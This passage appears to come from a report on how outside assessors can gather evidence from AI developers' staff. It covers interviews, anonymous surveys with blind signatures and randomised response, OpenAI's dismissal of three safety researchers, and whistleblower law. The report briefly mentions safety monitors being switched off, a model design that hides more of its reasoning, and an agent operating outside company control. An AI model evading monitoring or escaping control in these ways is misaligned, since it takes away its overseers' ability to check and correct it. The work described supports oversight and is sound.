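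Interviewees named more than one cause. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they now tried many more. Another said hiring was probably the biggest factor. Informal staff polls suggested much larger gains in personal productivity, but METR treated the polls as very weak evidence.

Anthropic's staff mostly described AI that assisted people. METR understood that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help. However, researchers told METR about "signs of life" that suggested this could change soon.

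Most of the METR team that worked on the assessment concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, but some did not. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* also reports disagreement and uncertainty within the team. Anthropic's own researchers did not agree on how much of the speed-up came from AI. Because even well-informed people disagreed, "about twice" is best read as the middle of a wide range.

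The METR evaluator who had been discussing a job with Anthropic declined the company's offer. A colleague without that conflict of interest reviewed the evaluator's work.

The team also looked for bottlenecks, such as shortages of data or computing power, that might slow Anthropic down over the next 12 months. It saw no evidence of a significant one. But METR was not confident in this conclusion, and its understanding of the bottlenecks had changed several times as it received more detailed information.

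### What Anthropic had not told the public

In its public risk report in August, Anthropic stated that AI had sped up its research by less than a factor of two. METR also read a private version, which was less definite. According to Brinsa, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two, and the company thought this was more likely too high than too low. Yet Anthropic considered it plausible that the overall factor exceeded two. METR calculated from figures in the private report that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97 times.

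The public statement was defensible, since 1.97 is less than two. But the threshold in Anthropic's own safety framework was two years of progress in one, so readers needed to know that the company was close to the threshold and unsure whether it had crossed it. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR's conclusion that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring."

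Anthropic deserves some credit for allowing METR to publish that criticism, and the conclusion that progress had roughly doubled, while its chief executive was calling on the industry to slow down. But it was also preparing to sell shares to the public. Investors may welcome rapid progress, so that conclusion may have been easier for Anthropic to allow than, say, evidence that its safeguards had failed.

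Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic also narrowed the investigation midway by dropping METR's planned check of how the company divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer. METR had not yet reached any conclusion, so although it could estimate how quickly Anthropic's models were improving, it could not verify how much of the company's computing power was going into safety.

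## Interviewing staff in private

When a company withholds records, its employees may still know roughly what is in them. OpenAI once promised 20% of its computing power to its Superalignment team, which worked on keeping very advanced AI under control. Jan Leike, who co-led the team, said when he resigned in 2024 that it had been "struggling for compute", according to Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent*. Outsiders learned this only because Leike left and chose to speak. An assessor who had interviewed him privately might have heard it months earlier, and could then have asked OpenAI for the allocation records to check his claim.

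### Choosing whom to see

The assessor should choose the interviewees from a full staff list. A manager who nominates them can unintentionally bias the sample by suggesting people who know the subject and explain it well. These are often the people who wrote the risk report, and they are less likely than others to notice what they left out of it. They are still worth interviewing, and METR counted interviews with "key employees" among its evidence for the 2025 pilot review of Anthropic.

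An assessor can find many of the other names in documents that show who opened an incident ticket, who was on call that night and who asked for more time before a release. The assessor should also choose some interviewees at random from the teams that train, test and monitor models, because the documents identify only people who appear in them.

Junior staff are worth interviewing because they run the tests and read the logs. A director may see a test marked "complete" when the engineer who ran it knows that half the cases crashed. Junior staff usually know less about why the company made a decision, so the assessor still has to ask the people who made it.

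People who left recently no longer have a manager to fear, but they may have other reasons to be careful. Transformer reports that Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who quit OpenAI in 2024, gave up equity so that he could criticise the company. Few people will give up that much to speak freely. The company can help by telling former employees in writing that their confidentiality agreements don't prevent them from talking to the assessor. Some former employees will have a grievance, and what they know will become out of date, so it is best to ask them about events that current staff or records can confirm.

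OpenAI's November agreements depart from this method because they let Apollo talk freely only to employees OpenAI has approved. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that in many cases OpenAI also approves each member of the assessors' teams. The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI, but Apollo also describes the list of approved employees in its own account of its terms.

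### Holding the conversation

Assessors should interview staff without a manager, company lawyer or other observer present. Even a friendly observer changes what people say, because the employee will have to work with that person afterwards. Being invited to an interview can also identify someone as a source. If an assessor interviews only four people and a damaging finding follows, colleagues will guess who talked. Routine interviews with dozens of people make the source harder to identify.

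Before asking any questions, the assessor should explain how confidential the interview is, including who will read the notes, whether the report might quote the employee without naming them, and what the assessor would have to hand over to a court. According to Clubic, METR's team at Anthropic keeps its work from other METR researchers, including those who collaborate with the company on other projects. This mainly protects Anthropic's secrets, but it also limits who can learn what an employee said.

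An inquiry that offers no confidentiality can miss evidence without anyone noticing. In March 2024, Sam Altman rejoined OpenAI's board after an investigation found that his conduct "did not mandate removal". Transformer cites a Washington Post report that employees had no way to share information with the investigators confidentially. Readers of the result could not tell whether staff had nothing to add or had held something back.

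A good interview begins with questions about specific events, such as "When did you last see someone cut a safety test short?", because the assessor can check the answers. A question like "Does the company take safety seriously?" invites a general verdict, and an employee who has just given one may then remember mostly the examples that support it. After the employee describes an event, the assessor asks who else was there and whether there was a ticket, a message or a calendar entry. The assessor asks for opinions last, but they are still useful, since an engineer's hunch about which system will fail next may be the best lead the assessor gets that day.

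### From a remark to a finding

Suppose an engineer tells an assessor, "They switched off the monitor for the big training run in March because they didn't want to know." The remark contains a factual claim and an accusation about motive, and the assessor has to check them separately.

The assessor asks the engineer how she knows. She did not see it happen, but a colleague complained about it at the time, and she remembers a message in a team channel. Interviewing that colleague would help, but if she heard it only from him, the two of them count as one source. The assessor therefore asks the company for every change to every monitor between January and April. The wide request gives a better picture and doesn't reveal which week the engineer talked about.

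The records could lead to different results:

- **Confirmed.** The monitor was off from 3 to 12 March, and a manager had approved the change to free up computing power. The company's risk report says that monitors covered all training runs. The assessor can report a nine-day gap and a false statement, but drops the accusation about motive because the only recorded reason is a different one.
- **Dropped.** Engineers moved the monitor to another service on 3 March, and it kept running. The colleague saw the old one go dark and drew the wrong conclusion.
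- **Unresolved.** The company has no records for those nine days. The assessor cannot say that the monitor was off, but can report that the company is unable to show it was on.

In the first case, the records are enough to support the published finding, so it need not mention the engineer. This is the best protection an assessor can give a source, but it isn't available when the serious part of the story is something a manager said aloud.

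### What assessors may publish from these conversations

Anthropic and OpenAI treat such unrecorded remarks differently. Anthropic encourages its staff to treat METR's team like colleagues and can require only narrow redactions. At OpenAI, Apollo cannot publish information from employee discussions unless the company confirms it in an official statement or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions, according to the terms thezvi quotes.

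Applied to a few kinds of remark, the announced terms work out roughly like this:

| What an employee says | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| A monitor was off for nine days, and the logs agree | Can publish | Can publish, because the logs establish it |
| A manager told a meeting to stop reporting minor alerts, and nobody wrote it down | Can publish as one employee's account | Can publish only if OpenAI attests |
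| A second person at the meeting separately gives the same account | Can publish with more confidence | Unclear, since the second account also comes from an employee discussion |
| The team thought the release was rushed | Can publish as an opinion | Can publish only if OpenAI attests |
| A new model design makes reasoning harder to monitor | Staff are not supposed to share details of the design | OpenAI can withhold or redact details to protect intellectual property |

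Redactions could still affect any row. Clubic reports that Anthropic fears leaks of model design details because evaluators may also work for other companies, but that it says it generally tries to share these details, after internal approval, when the stakes justify it.

METR's November assessment of Anthropic's research speed shows that unattested remarks can reach the public. It included what unnamed researchers had told METR about skipped experiments, hiring and AI's growing independence. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Boston 25 News, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Sam McCandlish described the work as separate from the company's new programme for evaluators, so the assessment is encouraging but does not fully test the employee-like arrangement.

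### For and against attestation

There is a reasonable case for OpenAI's rule. Employees misremember, repeat rumours and mistake an abandoned plan for a decision, and the company is often best placed to correct them. Staff may also talk more freely if they know a stray comment will not appear in a report. When OpenAI does attest to a claim, readers get a statement the company is accountable for, which is better than an anonymous remark. A false statement could have legal consequences, since California prohibits developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

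Financial auditors similarly ask managers to sign written representations about the accounts, but auditing standards treat these as a supplement to other evidence because managers have an interest in the result. Under Apollo's terms, whether readers see the evidence can depend on the company's signature.

That matters most for the problems that interviews are best at finding. If a manager dismissed a warning in conversation, there may be no log or email to prove it, so publication depends on OpenAI agreeing to confirm something embarrassing about itself. The company will find it easier to confirm harmless remarks than damaging ones, so the published testimony could make OpenAI look better than the full set of interviews would, even if everything Apollo publishes is true.

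Asking for an attestation can also expose the source. For example, if five people attended the meeting about minor alerts and only two of them are on Apollo's approved list, OpenAI will have two suspects as soon as Apollo asks it to confirm what the manager said.

Apollo's right to report a refusal is valuable because without it the rule would come close to giving OpenAI a veto over testimony. But a refusal is ambiguous, since the remark might be false, impossible for OpenAI to verify, or true and unwelcome. The two sides could reduce the ambiguity by setting a deadline for each request and requiring OpenAI to give a reason for refusing. Apollo could send its requests in batches, so that the timing of a request doesn't reveal which interview it came from, and publish how many OpenAI declined. The most useful change would be to count separate accounts from two direct witnesses as independent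 evidence.

On balance, the rule is too strict. An assessor can protect readers from rumours by labelling uncorroborated accounts as such and printing the company's reply beside them, as journalists do.

### The dismissal of three OpenAI researchers

Employees also have to decide whether it is safe to talk to an assessor. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, and two of them say the reasons the company gave concerned their contact with outsiders.

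Tomek Korbak had been the main technical contact for METR during the Hugging Face investigation. Mikita Balesni, a founding member of Apollo, had also worked on that investigation and was promoting an agreement between companies to keep models' reasoning readable. Jasmine Wang co-led OpenAI's work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough.

Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, which carries the Wall Street Journal's reporting, traces the dismissals to a leak inquiry. On 1 September, The Information reported that OpenAI's Astra model used a technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its reasoning. OpenAI began looking for the source, and its security staff asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones. They found that some of the researchers had used disappearing messages with an outside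 researcher on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. Balesni says the investigators named that person as Ryan Greenblatt, one of three people who wrote the independent report on Hugging Face. Greenblatt denies leaking anything to The Information. A week later, OpenAI called the three researchers into simultaneous meetings and fired them.

They say they were given different reasons for being fired. Korbak says he was told only that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, with no details and nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote in a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). Balesni says OpenAI told him he was speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as an accusation of leaking intellectual property, which he denies, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's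 commitment to safety* (2026). Wang says the stated reason was that she had repeatedly accessed an executive's email.

OpenAI says all three violated clear policies on handling sensitive information. In a statement printed in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, OpenAI's research leaders said they had found a breach beyond anything the researchers had described, and that the company had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. They did not say what the breach was, saying OpenAI generally keeps employment matters private. A spokeswoman later said OpenAI had not approved the use of Signal, but this wasn't the sole reason for the dismissals. She added that the company had no problem with Wang's email access itself, which makes the reason for Wang's dismissal harder to understand.

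### The researchers' letter

On 8 October, Korbak, Wang and Balesni published *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, Safety Advisory Group and Mission Advisory Council, which they described as responsible for overseeing safety at the company. They deny being the source of the leak. They write that OpenAI was still developing its policies for the Hugging Face investigation while Korbak was working on it, and that he tried to follow them. They add that Balesni kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details before sharing documents. They write that Wang had permission to use the executive's inbox for recruiting, and that she later asked the company to remove her access, which it failed to do. They say that when she opened a sensitive email by accident, she reported it within minutes.

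The letter asks OpenAI to keep Altman's promise to admit outside assessors with employee-like access, to avoid developments that make its models harder to monitor, and to protect open discussion between its researchers and outsiders. The last request includes written rules on how staff may work with external safety organisations, "so that no one has to guess where the shifting lines now are."

OpenAI said it strongly agreed with the recommendations. In *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, thezvi points out that the company would have said so whether or not it meant it, and proposes clear and reasonable rules for staff as an early test. The November agreements partly meet that test, because employees on Apollo's approved list now have explicit permission to talk, but other employees have good reason not to.

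The public evidence does not settle whether the dismissals were fair. OpenAI has published no proof, and the researchers have an obvious interest in defending their own conduct. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), dated nine months before the dismissals, lists "using non-approved communication channels" as an example of misconduct involving business records, so OpenAI did not invent its objection to Signal afterwards. Korbak replies that disappearing messages are basic good security in Silicon Valley. It would help to know whether OpenAI had ever punished anyone else for using them.

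### The effect on colleagues

Korbak told the Journal that former colleagues were now afraid to talk to third parties or raise safety concerns. This is second-hand testimony from someone in a dispute with the company, and nobody has published a count of employees who feel this way. thezvi noticed that current OpenAI staff had not commented. Their silence could be due to fear, legal advice or not knowing the facts.

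OpenAI's staff had been unusually outspoken before the dismissals. According to the letter, 394 of them signed a petition for slower AI development. Korbak had posted that he was "quite unhappy with much of what OpenAI does" and very happy to be allowed to say so. This supports OpenAI's claim that it tolerated dissent, at least until October.

Still, the dismissals could frighten staff even if OpenAI was right to dismiss the three people. Since the company has not explained what they did, their colleagues cannot easily tell what to avoid doing, and the safest course is to avoid assessors. An assessor can look for this effect by recording how many people in each team decline an interview. It would also help to agree in writing on approved ways to make contact, so that nobody has to choose between using a monitored work account and breaking a rule.

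### Legal protection, and where it stops

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, bars developers from punishing certain employees for disclosing serious dangers, or from using contracts to silence them. This protection applies when the employee has reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken the act.

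The protection covers only employees whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, which excludes many engineers and all outside contractors. It also applies only when an employee discloses to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager over them, or another covered employee with the power to investigate or fix the problem, so it doesn't cover what they tell an assessor from METR or Apollo. California's older whistleblower law covers employees in general, but mainly when they report suspected lawbreaking to a public body or to someone with authority inside the company.

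Korbak says OpenAI's stated reason was his communication with METR, which California's AI law does not protect. But he believes the real reason was that he had warned for months that the company was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning. The law could protect those warnings if they met its test for danger and he raised them with his managers.

The EU's Whistleblower Directive covers more people, including contractors and former employees, and since August 2026 it has applied to breaches of the EU's AI Act. It protects people who report a breach through the company's internal channel or to a competent authority. It also protects public disclosure in some circumstances, for example if earlier reports brought no proper response or the danger to the public is imminent. A private conversation with an assessor the company has invited does not normally count as any of these. The directive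 also does not cover conduct that is reckless but legal, and an employee in San Francisco generally could not rely on it.

However, the directive allows a company to appoint an outside party to run its internal reporting channel. If a developer gave an assessor that role, a breach reported to the assessor would count as an internal report. The assessor would then have to acknowledge the report within seven days and provide feedback within three months, which is a substantial commitment for a team of six.

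Company policies leave the same gap. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that its policy protects disclosures to any government agency that enforces laws or regulations. In its published explanation of the policy, OpenAI distinguishes raising a concern from revealing a trade secret, which remains forbidden unless the law protects the disclosure. An employee who tells an assessor how a new model works may be doing both.

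Until the law changes, the access agreement is the best place to close this gap. In it, the company can promise not to punish anyone for what they tell the assessor in good faith, agree to send that promise to all staff, and let employees enforce it themselves. Anthropic's encouragement to share is a good start, because it would be awkward for the company to punish someone for doing what it asked. But employees can't enforce encouragement, so someone who accidentally mentions model architecture would still depend on Anthropic choosing not to punish them.

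## Designing an anonymous all-staff survey

Interviews can turn up a problem, and an all-staff survey can show how common it is. Designing the survey is difficult mostly because employees will answer frankly only if they believe that nobody can trace their answers, but the assessor also needs to know that the answers come from employees.

### Staff surveys at AI developers so far

No outside assessor appears to have published an all-staff survey about safety at an AI developer. METR's list of its work up to 5 November 2026 does not include one. METR relied on other evidence in its reviews of Anthropic's August report, and asked for private interviews in its proposal of 14 October.

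Anthropic has surveyed some of its employees, mostly about subjects other than safety problems. *Anthropic Engineers Sound the Alarm About AI* (Shibu, 2025) describes a study of how AI was changing work at the company. Anthropic, which then had about 3,000 employees, surveyed 132 engineers and conducted 53 interviews. One employee said it felt like "coming to work every day to put myself out of a job". This suggests that at least some staff will tell company researchers uncomfortable things about their own prospects, but they may be less willing to say that a manager ignored a danger.

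Anthropic's February 2026 risk report drew on a survey of 16 staff about risk. METR objected to the small sample, the coarse questions and the way Anthropic framed them. METR also cited its own earlier research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions.

The informal polls that METR saw in the autumn had a similar weakness. According to The Indian Express, staff using Anthropic's most capable internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. They had to guess how much they would have done without AI, and nobody can check that guess. A safety survey will get better evidence by asking staff what they saw.

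### Who sends the survey and who holds the answers

The assessor should write the questions and send the invitations. If the human resources department sends them, many employees will assume that it also reads the replies. But employees may mistake an unexpected email from an outside organisation for phishing, so the chief executive should announce the survey first. The announcement should say that taking part is voluntary, that staff may discuss confidential work in their answers, and that the company will not try to find out who said what.

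The raw answers should stay on a system the assessor controls, or with a survey firm that works for the assessor. The contract should bar the company from seeing individual answers, even with names removed, because a manager may recognise an incident from two details. It should also set a deletion date and specify what the assessor will do if a court demands the answers. An assessor cannot hand over information it never collected, so it should turn off IP address logging and store only the day each answer arrived.

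Answers can also leak through AI tools. An assessor who uses the developer's own model to read survey comments, as the Hugging Face investigators did with transcripts, could be sending those comments to the company's servers. Reading the comments by hand, or with a model that runs on the assessor's own machines, is safer.

The agreement also has to specify what the assessor can publish. OpenAI's attestation rule for Apollo, as thezvi quotes it, covers "employee discussions", and it is unclear whether that includes survey answers. If it does, Apollo might need OpenAI's signature to report that, say, 60 of 400 researchers had seen a test cut short. Before invitations go out, both sides should agree that the assessor may publish totals.

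### Inviting everyone

The assessor should start with the payroll list when deciding who receives the survey, because a list that a manager compiles for the survey may leave people out. The assessor should then add contractors, employees on leave and recent joiners. Contractors can see things that employees do not. For example, Anthropic's contractors may have done so when they chatted with its models without bioweapon filters. The assessor can then compare the number of people on the list with the number of active staff accounts and ask the company to explain any large difference.

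Surveying all staff costs more than surveying only the safety teams, but it makes respondents harder to identify. It also reaches useful witnesses on other teams. Someone in finance may know how much computing power a safety team actually received, and a recruiter may have heard why people left.

Two or three weeks is long enough for most people to reply, unless the company is launching a model then. The assessor should send every reminder to everyone, because it should not know who has already answered. It also needs to record how many people it invited and how many answered, since people who don't answer may differ from those who do.

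### Checking that respondents are employees

If anyone with the link can answer, a rival or a prankster can take part, and one angry employee can answer many times. Giving each employee a personal link would prevent this but would also let the assessor see who wrote each answer. There are several ways to prevent misuse while keeping answers anonymous.

The simplest way to limit an anonymous survey to staff needs no cryptography. The assessor puts a box of identical sealed envelopes in each office, each containing a different random code that opens the survey once. An employee shows a staff badge and takes any envelope, and nobody records which one. This is easy for staff to understand, but it doesn't work for people who are never in an office.

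Two organisations can also divide the job. A university emails one code to each employee, while the assessor receives the answers and a list of valid codes without names. The university knows who received each code but sees no answers, so the two could identify someone only by combining their records. To prevent this, the university should delete its list as soon as it has sent the invitations. The codes also pass through the company's email system, which is another reason never to show the company an answer together with its code.

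A blind signature gives stronger protection. The cryptographer David Chaum invented this technique in the early 1980s, and in a survey it would work as follows:

1. The employee's phone creates a long random number, called a token, and disguises it by combining it with a second random number.
2. The employee uses a work email address to prove that they work at the company. The assessor then signs the disguised token, and does this only once for each employee.
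3. The phone removes the disguise. This leaves a valid signature on the original token, which the assessor has never seen.
4. A day or more later, the employee submits the survey with the token. The assessor checks its own signature and confirms that nobody has used the token before.

In the version that uses RSA, a common encryption method, the assessor signs a number *m* by raising it to a secret power *d*. Anyone can check the signature with a matching public power *e*. All the arithmetic uses remainders after division by a large public number. The phone picks a random number *r* and sends the assessor *m* × *r*^*e*. The assessor raises this to the power *d*, which gives *m*^*d* × *r* because the two powers cancel for *r*. The phone then divides by *r* to get *m*^*d*, the signature on *m*.

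The assessor learns who collected a token but not which answers were submitted with it. The delay in the last step makes it harder to match people to answers by timing, since an answer that arrives a minute after someone collects a token probably came from that person. Most employees won't check the mathematics, but AI developers employ people who can. Publishing the code a few weeks before the survey would let them look for mistakes and tell their colleagues what they found.

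### Asking about events

Survey questions, like interview questions, should be about events that the assessor can check. Each should also cover a fixed period and ask about only one thing. The Movchan Agency survey that Mousicos reported did neither.

The following four questions would suit most AI developers.

| Question | What it could reveal |
|---|---|
| In the past six months, did you see anyone record a safety test as complete before it had finished? | Test records that the company, and the writers of its risk report, should not rely on |
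| In the past six months, did you have a serious safety concern that you did not raise with anyone who could act on it? | Problems that appear in no email, ticket or minutes, and how many people keep quiet |
| Think of the last safety concern you raised. What had happened four weeks later? | The point at which warnings stall, and whether staff ever hear the reasons for a decision |
| Do you know of a fact about your own work that is missing from the latest public risk report and would change a reader's view of the danger? | Information that one team has and the report's writers do not |

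The second question needs a follow-up about the reason, with choices such as fear for one's job, not knowing whom to tell, and assuming someone else had already reported the problem. A company would fix each of these differently. For the third question, the choices could include "someone fixed it", "someone explained why they would not fix it", "I heard nothing" and "someone told me to drop it". Answers to the fourth may describe facts that the company removed only from the public version of its report, so the assessor should check them against the private version.

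The first question should also offer the choices "no" and "I was not in a position to know". If 1,500 people answer, and 30 choose yes, 120 choose no and 1,350 say they could not have known, the yes answers make up only 2% of the total but 20% of the people who were in a position to see the problem. Without the extra choice, most of the 1,350 would probably answer no, and the result would look reassuring.

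If 30 people answer yes, they could all be reporting the same test. Asking for the month and the general kind of test would help the assessor tell a single incident from a repeated practice. Neither detail is likely to identify anyone in a large department.

Before sending the survey, the assessor should test the questions on a few former employees, who can point out, for example, that two teams use the word "complete" differently or that everyone at the company calls the risk report by another name.

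### Using free text and following up a report

A survey's questions cover only the problems that its authors have thought of. A final open question, such as "What should we have asked about?", lets employees raise others. The assessor should store these comments separately from the other answers, so that a comment does not appear next to its writer's department. The assessor should also treat the comments as leads rather than count them, because employees who write comments are unlikely to be typical.

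Some comments will be serious but too vague to act on. For example, someone may write, "We turned off monitoring for one of the big runs and nobody told the safety team." The assessor needs to know which run, but doesn't know whom to ask because the survey is anonymous.

Whistleblowing software lets an assessor ask anonymous employees follow-up questions. After submitting a comment, the employee receives a long random passphrase that opens a private mailbox on the assessor's system. The assessor leaves questions there, and the employee can return to answer them without giving a name. The survey should tell people when to check the mailbox, for instance one week and three weeks after they submit, because the assessor can't alert them to new questions.

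The assessor should ask about facts it can check, such as the month, the system, and whether a ticket or message exists. It can then ask the company for a wide set of records, as it would after an interview. If the employee never replies, the assessor can still look for the event in the logs. If it finds nothing, the comment remains an unconfirmed lead.

A few reports may be too urgent to wait a week for a reply. If someone writes that an agent is operating outside the company's control, for example, the delay could be dangerous. The access agreement should name a director or senior security officer whom the assessor will call immediately in such cases, and the survey should warn staff about this exception before they write anything. The assessor can pass on the substance in its own words and keep the original comment confidential.

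### How anonymity fails

A company can still identify people in a survey without names, because it already knows a great deal about its staff. Background questions are the most common weakness. A survey that asks people to choose from four offices, six departments, three grades and two lengths of service sorts them into 144 possible groups. At a company of 1,500, that is about ten people per group on average, but many groups will contain only one person. Asking only for a broad department and whether the respondent manages other people is safer. This makes it harder for the assessor to locate a problem, but employees can name their team in the free-text box.

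The assessor also needs a minimum group size for publishing results, and ten respondents is reasonable. The assessor must count only people who answered, because four replies from a team of 30 give those four very little anonymity. Even in a group of 12, a unanimous answer reveals what each person said. The assessor can then publish "more than 90%" or merge the group with another one.

If the assessor publishes overlapping totals, readers can subtract one from another to work out the answers of a group below the minimum size. For example, if a report gives 60 yes answers from 400 researchers and its appendix gives 57 from the 394 researchers outside the Zurich office, readers can tell that three of the six people in Zurich said yes. Leaving one small team out of a table does not help if the table gives the overall total and the figures for every other team. The assessor has to hide at least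 one more team as well, or combine small teams before calculating anything. It must also check the company's private tables against the public ones, because the company will have both.

Writing style can identify people too. Colleagues may recognise a favourite phrase, and an AI developer has years of its employees' messages and excellent tools for comparing texts. The assessor should never show comments to the company and should publish paraphrases instead of quotations. Even a paraphrase can identify someone if it contains a fact only one person could have known, so the assessor may need to find the same fact in the records before using it.

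Employers can monitor company laptops and networks, so staff should answer on a personal phone using mobile data. The invitation can include a QR code that they scan from the laptop's screen. An employer may still ask staff to unlock their phones, as OpenAI asked three researchers to do during its leak inquiry. A survey that runs in a private browser window leaves fewer traces on the phone than an app or an email would. Employees should write the mailbox passphrase on paper. The company should also promise in the contract not to search its logs for visits to the survey.

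### Randomised response

Some employees will not trust any of these precautions, especially when answering questions about their own misconduct. Randomised response, a method the statistician Stanley Warner published in 1965, protects people even if someone later links their names to their answers. Each person responds to either a sensitive statement or its opposite, chosen at random, and only that person knows which.

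An assessor could use randomized response with the statement "I have changed or left out a safety result because a manager asked me to" and its opposite, "I have never changed or left out a safety result because a manager asked me to." Each employee privately flips two coins. Anyone who gets two heads answers "yes" or "no" to the opposite statement, and everyone else answers the original. The survey records only the "yes" or "no". Real coins are better than a random number on a screen, because a computer could record the number.

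Call the probability of getting the original statement *P*, which is 0.75 with two coins, and call the true share of people who changed a result *π*. People who changed a result say yes when they get the original statement, and everyone else says yes when they get its opposite. So, on average:

observed yes share = *P* × *π* + (1 − *P*) × (1 − *π*)

Rearranging this gives the estimate:

*π* = (observed yes share − (1 − *P*)) ÷ (2*P* − 1)

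If 30% of employees say yes, the estimate is (0.30 − 0.25) ÷ (0.75 − 0.25), or 10%. The assessor learns that about one employee in ten changed or left out a result, but not whether any particular person did.

A yes does not prove that an employee changed a result. If 10% of employees have changed a result, then 7.5% of all employees say yes because they changed one and got the original statement, and 22.5% say yes because they did not change one and got the opposite statement. Someone who says yes therefore has a 25% chance of having changed a result, which is higher than the 10% for staff in general but much too low to justify punishing anyone.

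The coins also add a lot of noise. With *n* respondents, the variance of the estimate is the observed yes share times the observed no share, divided by *n*(2*P* − 1)². In this example, that is 0.21 ÷ (0.25*n*), or 0.84 ÷ *n*. A direct question that everyone answered honestly would have a variance of 0.10 × 0.90 ÷ *n*, or 0.09 ÷ *n*. The randomised version therefore has about nine times the variance and a margin of error about three times as wide.

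| Number answering | 95% margin around 10%, direct question | 95% margin around 10%, two coins |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | ± 5.9 points | ± 18 points |
| 1,000 | ± 1.9 points | ± 5.7 points |
| 5,000 | ± 0.8 points | ± 2.5 points |

With 1,000 answers, the assessor can say the share is probably between about 4% and 16%, which is enough to show that the problem exists. The method is almost useless with only 100 answers, so the assessor cannot use it to tell which team has the problem.

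The assessor can reduce the noise by raising *P*, but this weakens the protection. At *P* = 0.9, the variance falls to about 2.6 times that of a direct question, but there is now a 50% chance that someone who says yes has changed a result. At *P* = 0.5, the answers carry no information, and the formula divides by zero.

The method also depends on people following the instructions. An innocent employee who gets two heads has to say yes, and some won't want to. If one person in ten says no whatever the coins show, the share of yes answers in the example falls from 30% to 27%, and the estimate drops from 10% to 4%. If the share in a large survey is well below 25%, the assessor knows that people have broken the rules, because two heads alone should produce about 25% yes answers.

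Randomised response is best for one or two admissions that people would otherwise refuse to make. Most of the survey should use ordinary questions, since the assessor cannot follow up a yes that may only reflect a coin toss. Some staff will already know of randomised response. Google has used a version of it to collect statistics from its Chrome browser.

### The AI Whistleblower Initiative's survey

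A nonprofit called the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI) is already trying to survey staff across the industry without the companies' help. It invites any employee of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft AI, OpenAI or xAI to answer questions about safety concerns and how companies handle them. AIWI developed the survey with Coventry University, whose ethics board approved the structure and questions. The Information reports that AIWI began in Berlin, and that it also campaigns for whistleblower protections and supports individual whistleblowers.

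The survey has a core part that takes about five minutes and an optional extension that takes ten. It covers four subjects: what concerns employees could raise, what stops them from speaking up, how companies evaluate concerns, and which channels exist for disclosing them. AIWI had good reason to ask about channels because five of the six AI companies it checked in an earlier campaign had not published their whistleblowing policies. That check covered only transparency, not the quality of the policies.

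AIWI follows much of the advice for invited assessors. It offers a QR code so that people can switch from a work computer to a personal device, makes every question optional, and stores any contact details separately from the answers. Employees who want to say more can book an encrypted call under an email alias. Respondents don't have to name their employer, and AIWI promises not to compare or rank companies. That promise removes one reason to exaggerate, since nobody can use the survey to make an employer look better or worse than a rival. It also means the published report will not show which company has the most to fix.

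Checking that respondents are employees is harder for AIWI, because no company has given it a staff list. Instead, it recruits partly through routes that give some indication of who is answering, and asks small questions about the industry that only an insider should be able to answer. It also looks for odd patterns in how people move through the survey, and removes contradictory answers afterwards. These checks should catch most pranksters, but would probably not stop a recent ex-employee or an insider who patiently answered several times.

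The third method also appears to conflict with AIWI's privacy promises. AIWI promises "no metadata collection" in the survey's introduction, but says in its answers to common questions that it monitors "metadata on survey completion". The two statements may be compatible if AIWI means only that it records how long people take, and not their internet addresses. But the people AIWI most needs to reach will notice the difference, so it should list exactly what it records.

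AIWI plans to publish a report but had not released results by June 2026. It has no staff lists, so it cannot report what share of each company's employees answered. Because it campaigns for whistleblowers, it also has an interest in finding that people struggle to speak up, so publishing the full wording of its questions beside the results would help. The survey's great advantage is that no company can narrow the questions, redact the answers or cancel it.

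### The Baker panel's survey at BP

The oil industry has a precedent for a survey run by outsiders with the company's cooperation. On 23 March 2005, an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 people and injured more than 170. The US Chemical Safety Board, which investigates industrial accidents, urged BP to commission an independent panel to examine safety at all five of its American refineries. James Baker, a former US secretary of state, chaired the panel, which published its report in January 2007.

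The panel studied process safety, which means preventing the fires, explosions and toxic leaks that can kill many people at once. Personal safety concerns more ordinary accidents, such as falls and burns. BP had paid close attention to personal injury rates, and their improvement encouraged its managers to think its refineries were safe. But a refinery can go years without a serious fall while its pressure valves deteriorate. An AI developer could make a similar mistake by treating a low rate of harmful chatbot answers as evidence that its internal agents are under control.

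The panel gave an anonymous questionnaire to workers at all five refineries, including those that had not had a disaster. Workers rated how much they agreed with statements on six themes: reporting, the company's commitment to process safety, supervisors' support, procedures and equipment, workers' power to act, and training. The statements covered, for example, whether managers cared more about correcting a hazard than assigning blame, and whether operators could shut down a unit they thought was dangerous. Thousands of people answered, so the panel could compare refineries and kinds of job without identifying individuals.

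The results differed sharply between sites. Workers at Cherry Point in Washington State gave the most favourable answers, while those at Texas City and at Toledo, Ohio, generally gave the least favourable. Managers also tended to rate process safety higher than the operators and maintenance workers who handled the equipment. Injury rates could not have shown either pattern. The Toledo result was especially useful because it suggested that another refinery had serious weaknesses before any explosion had drawn attention to them.

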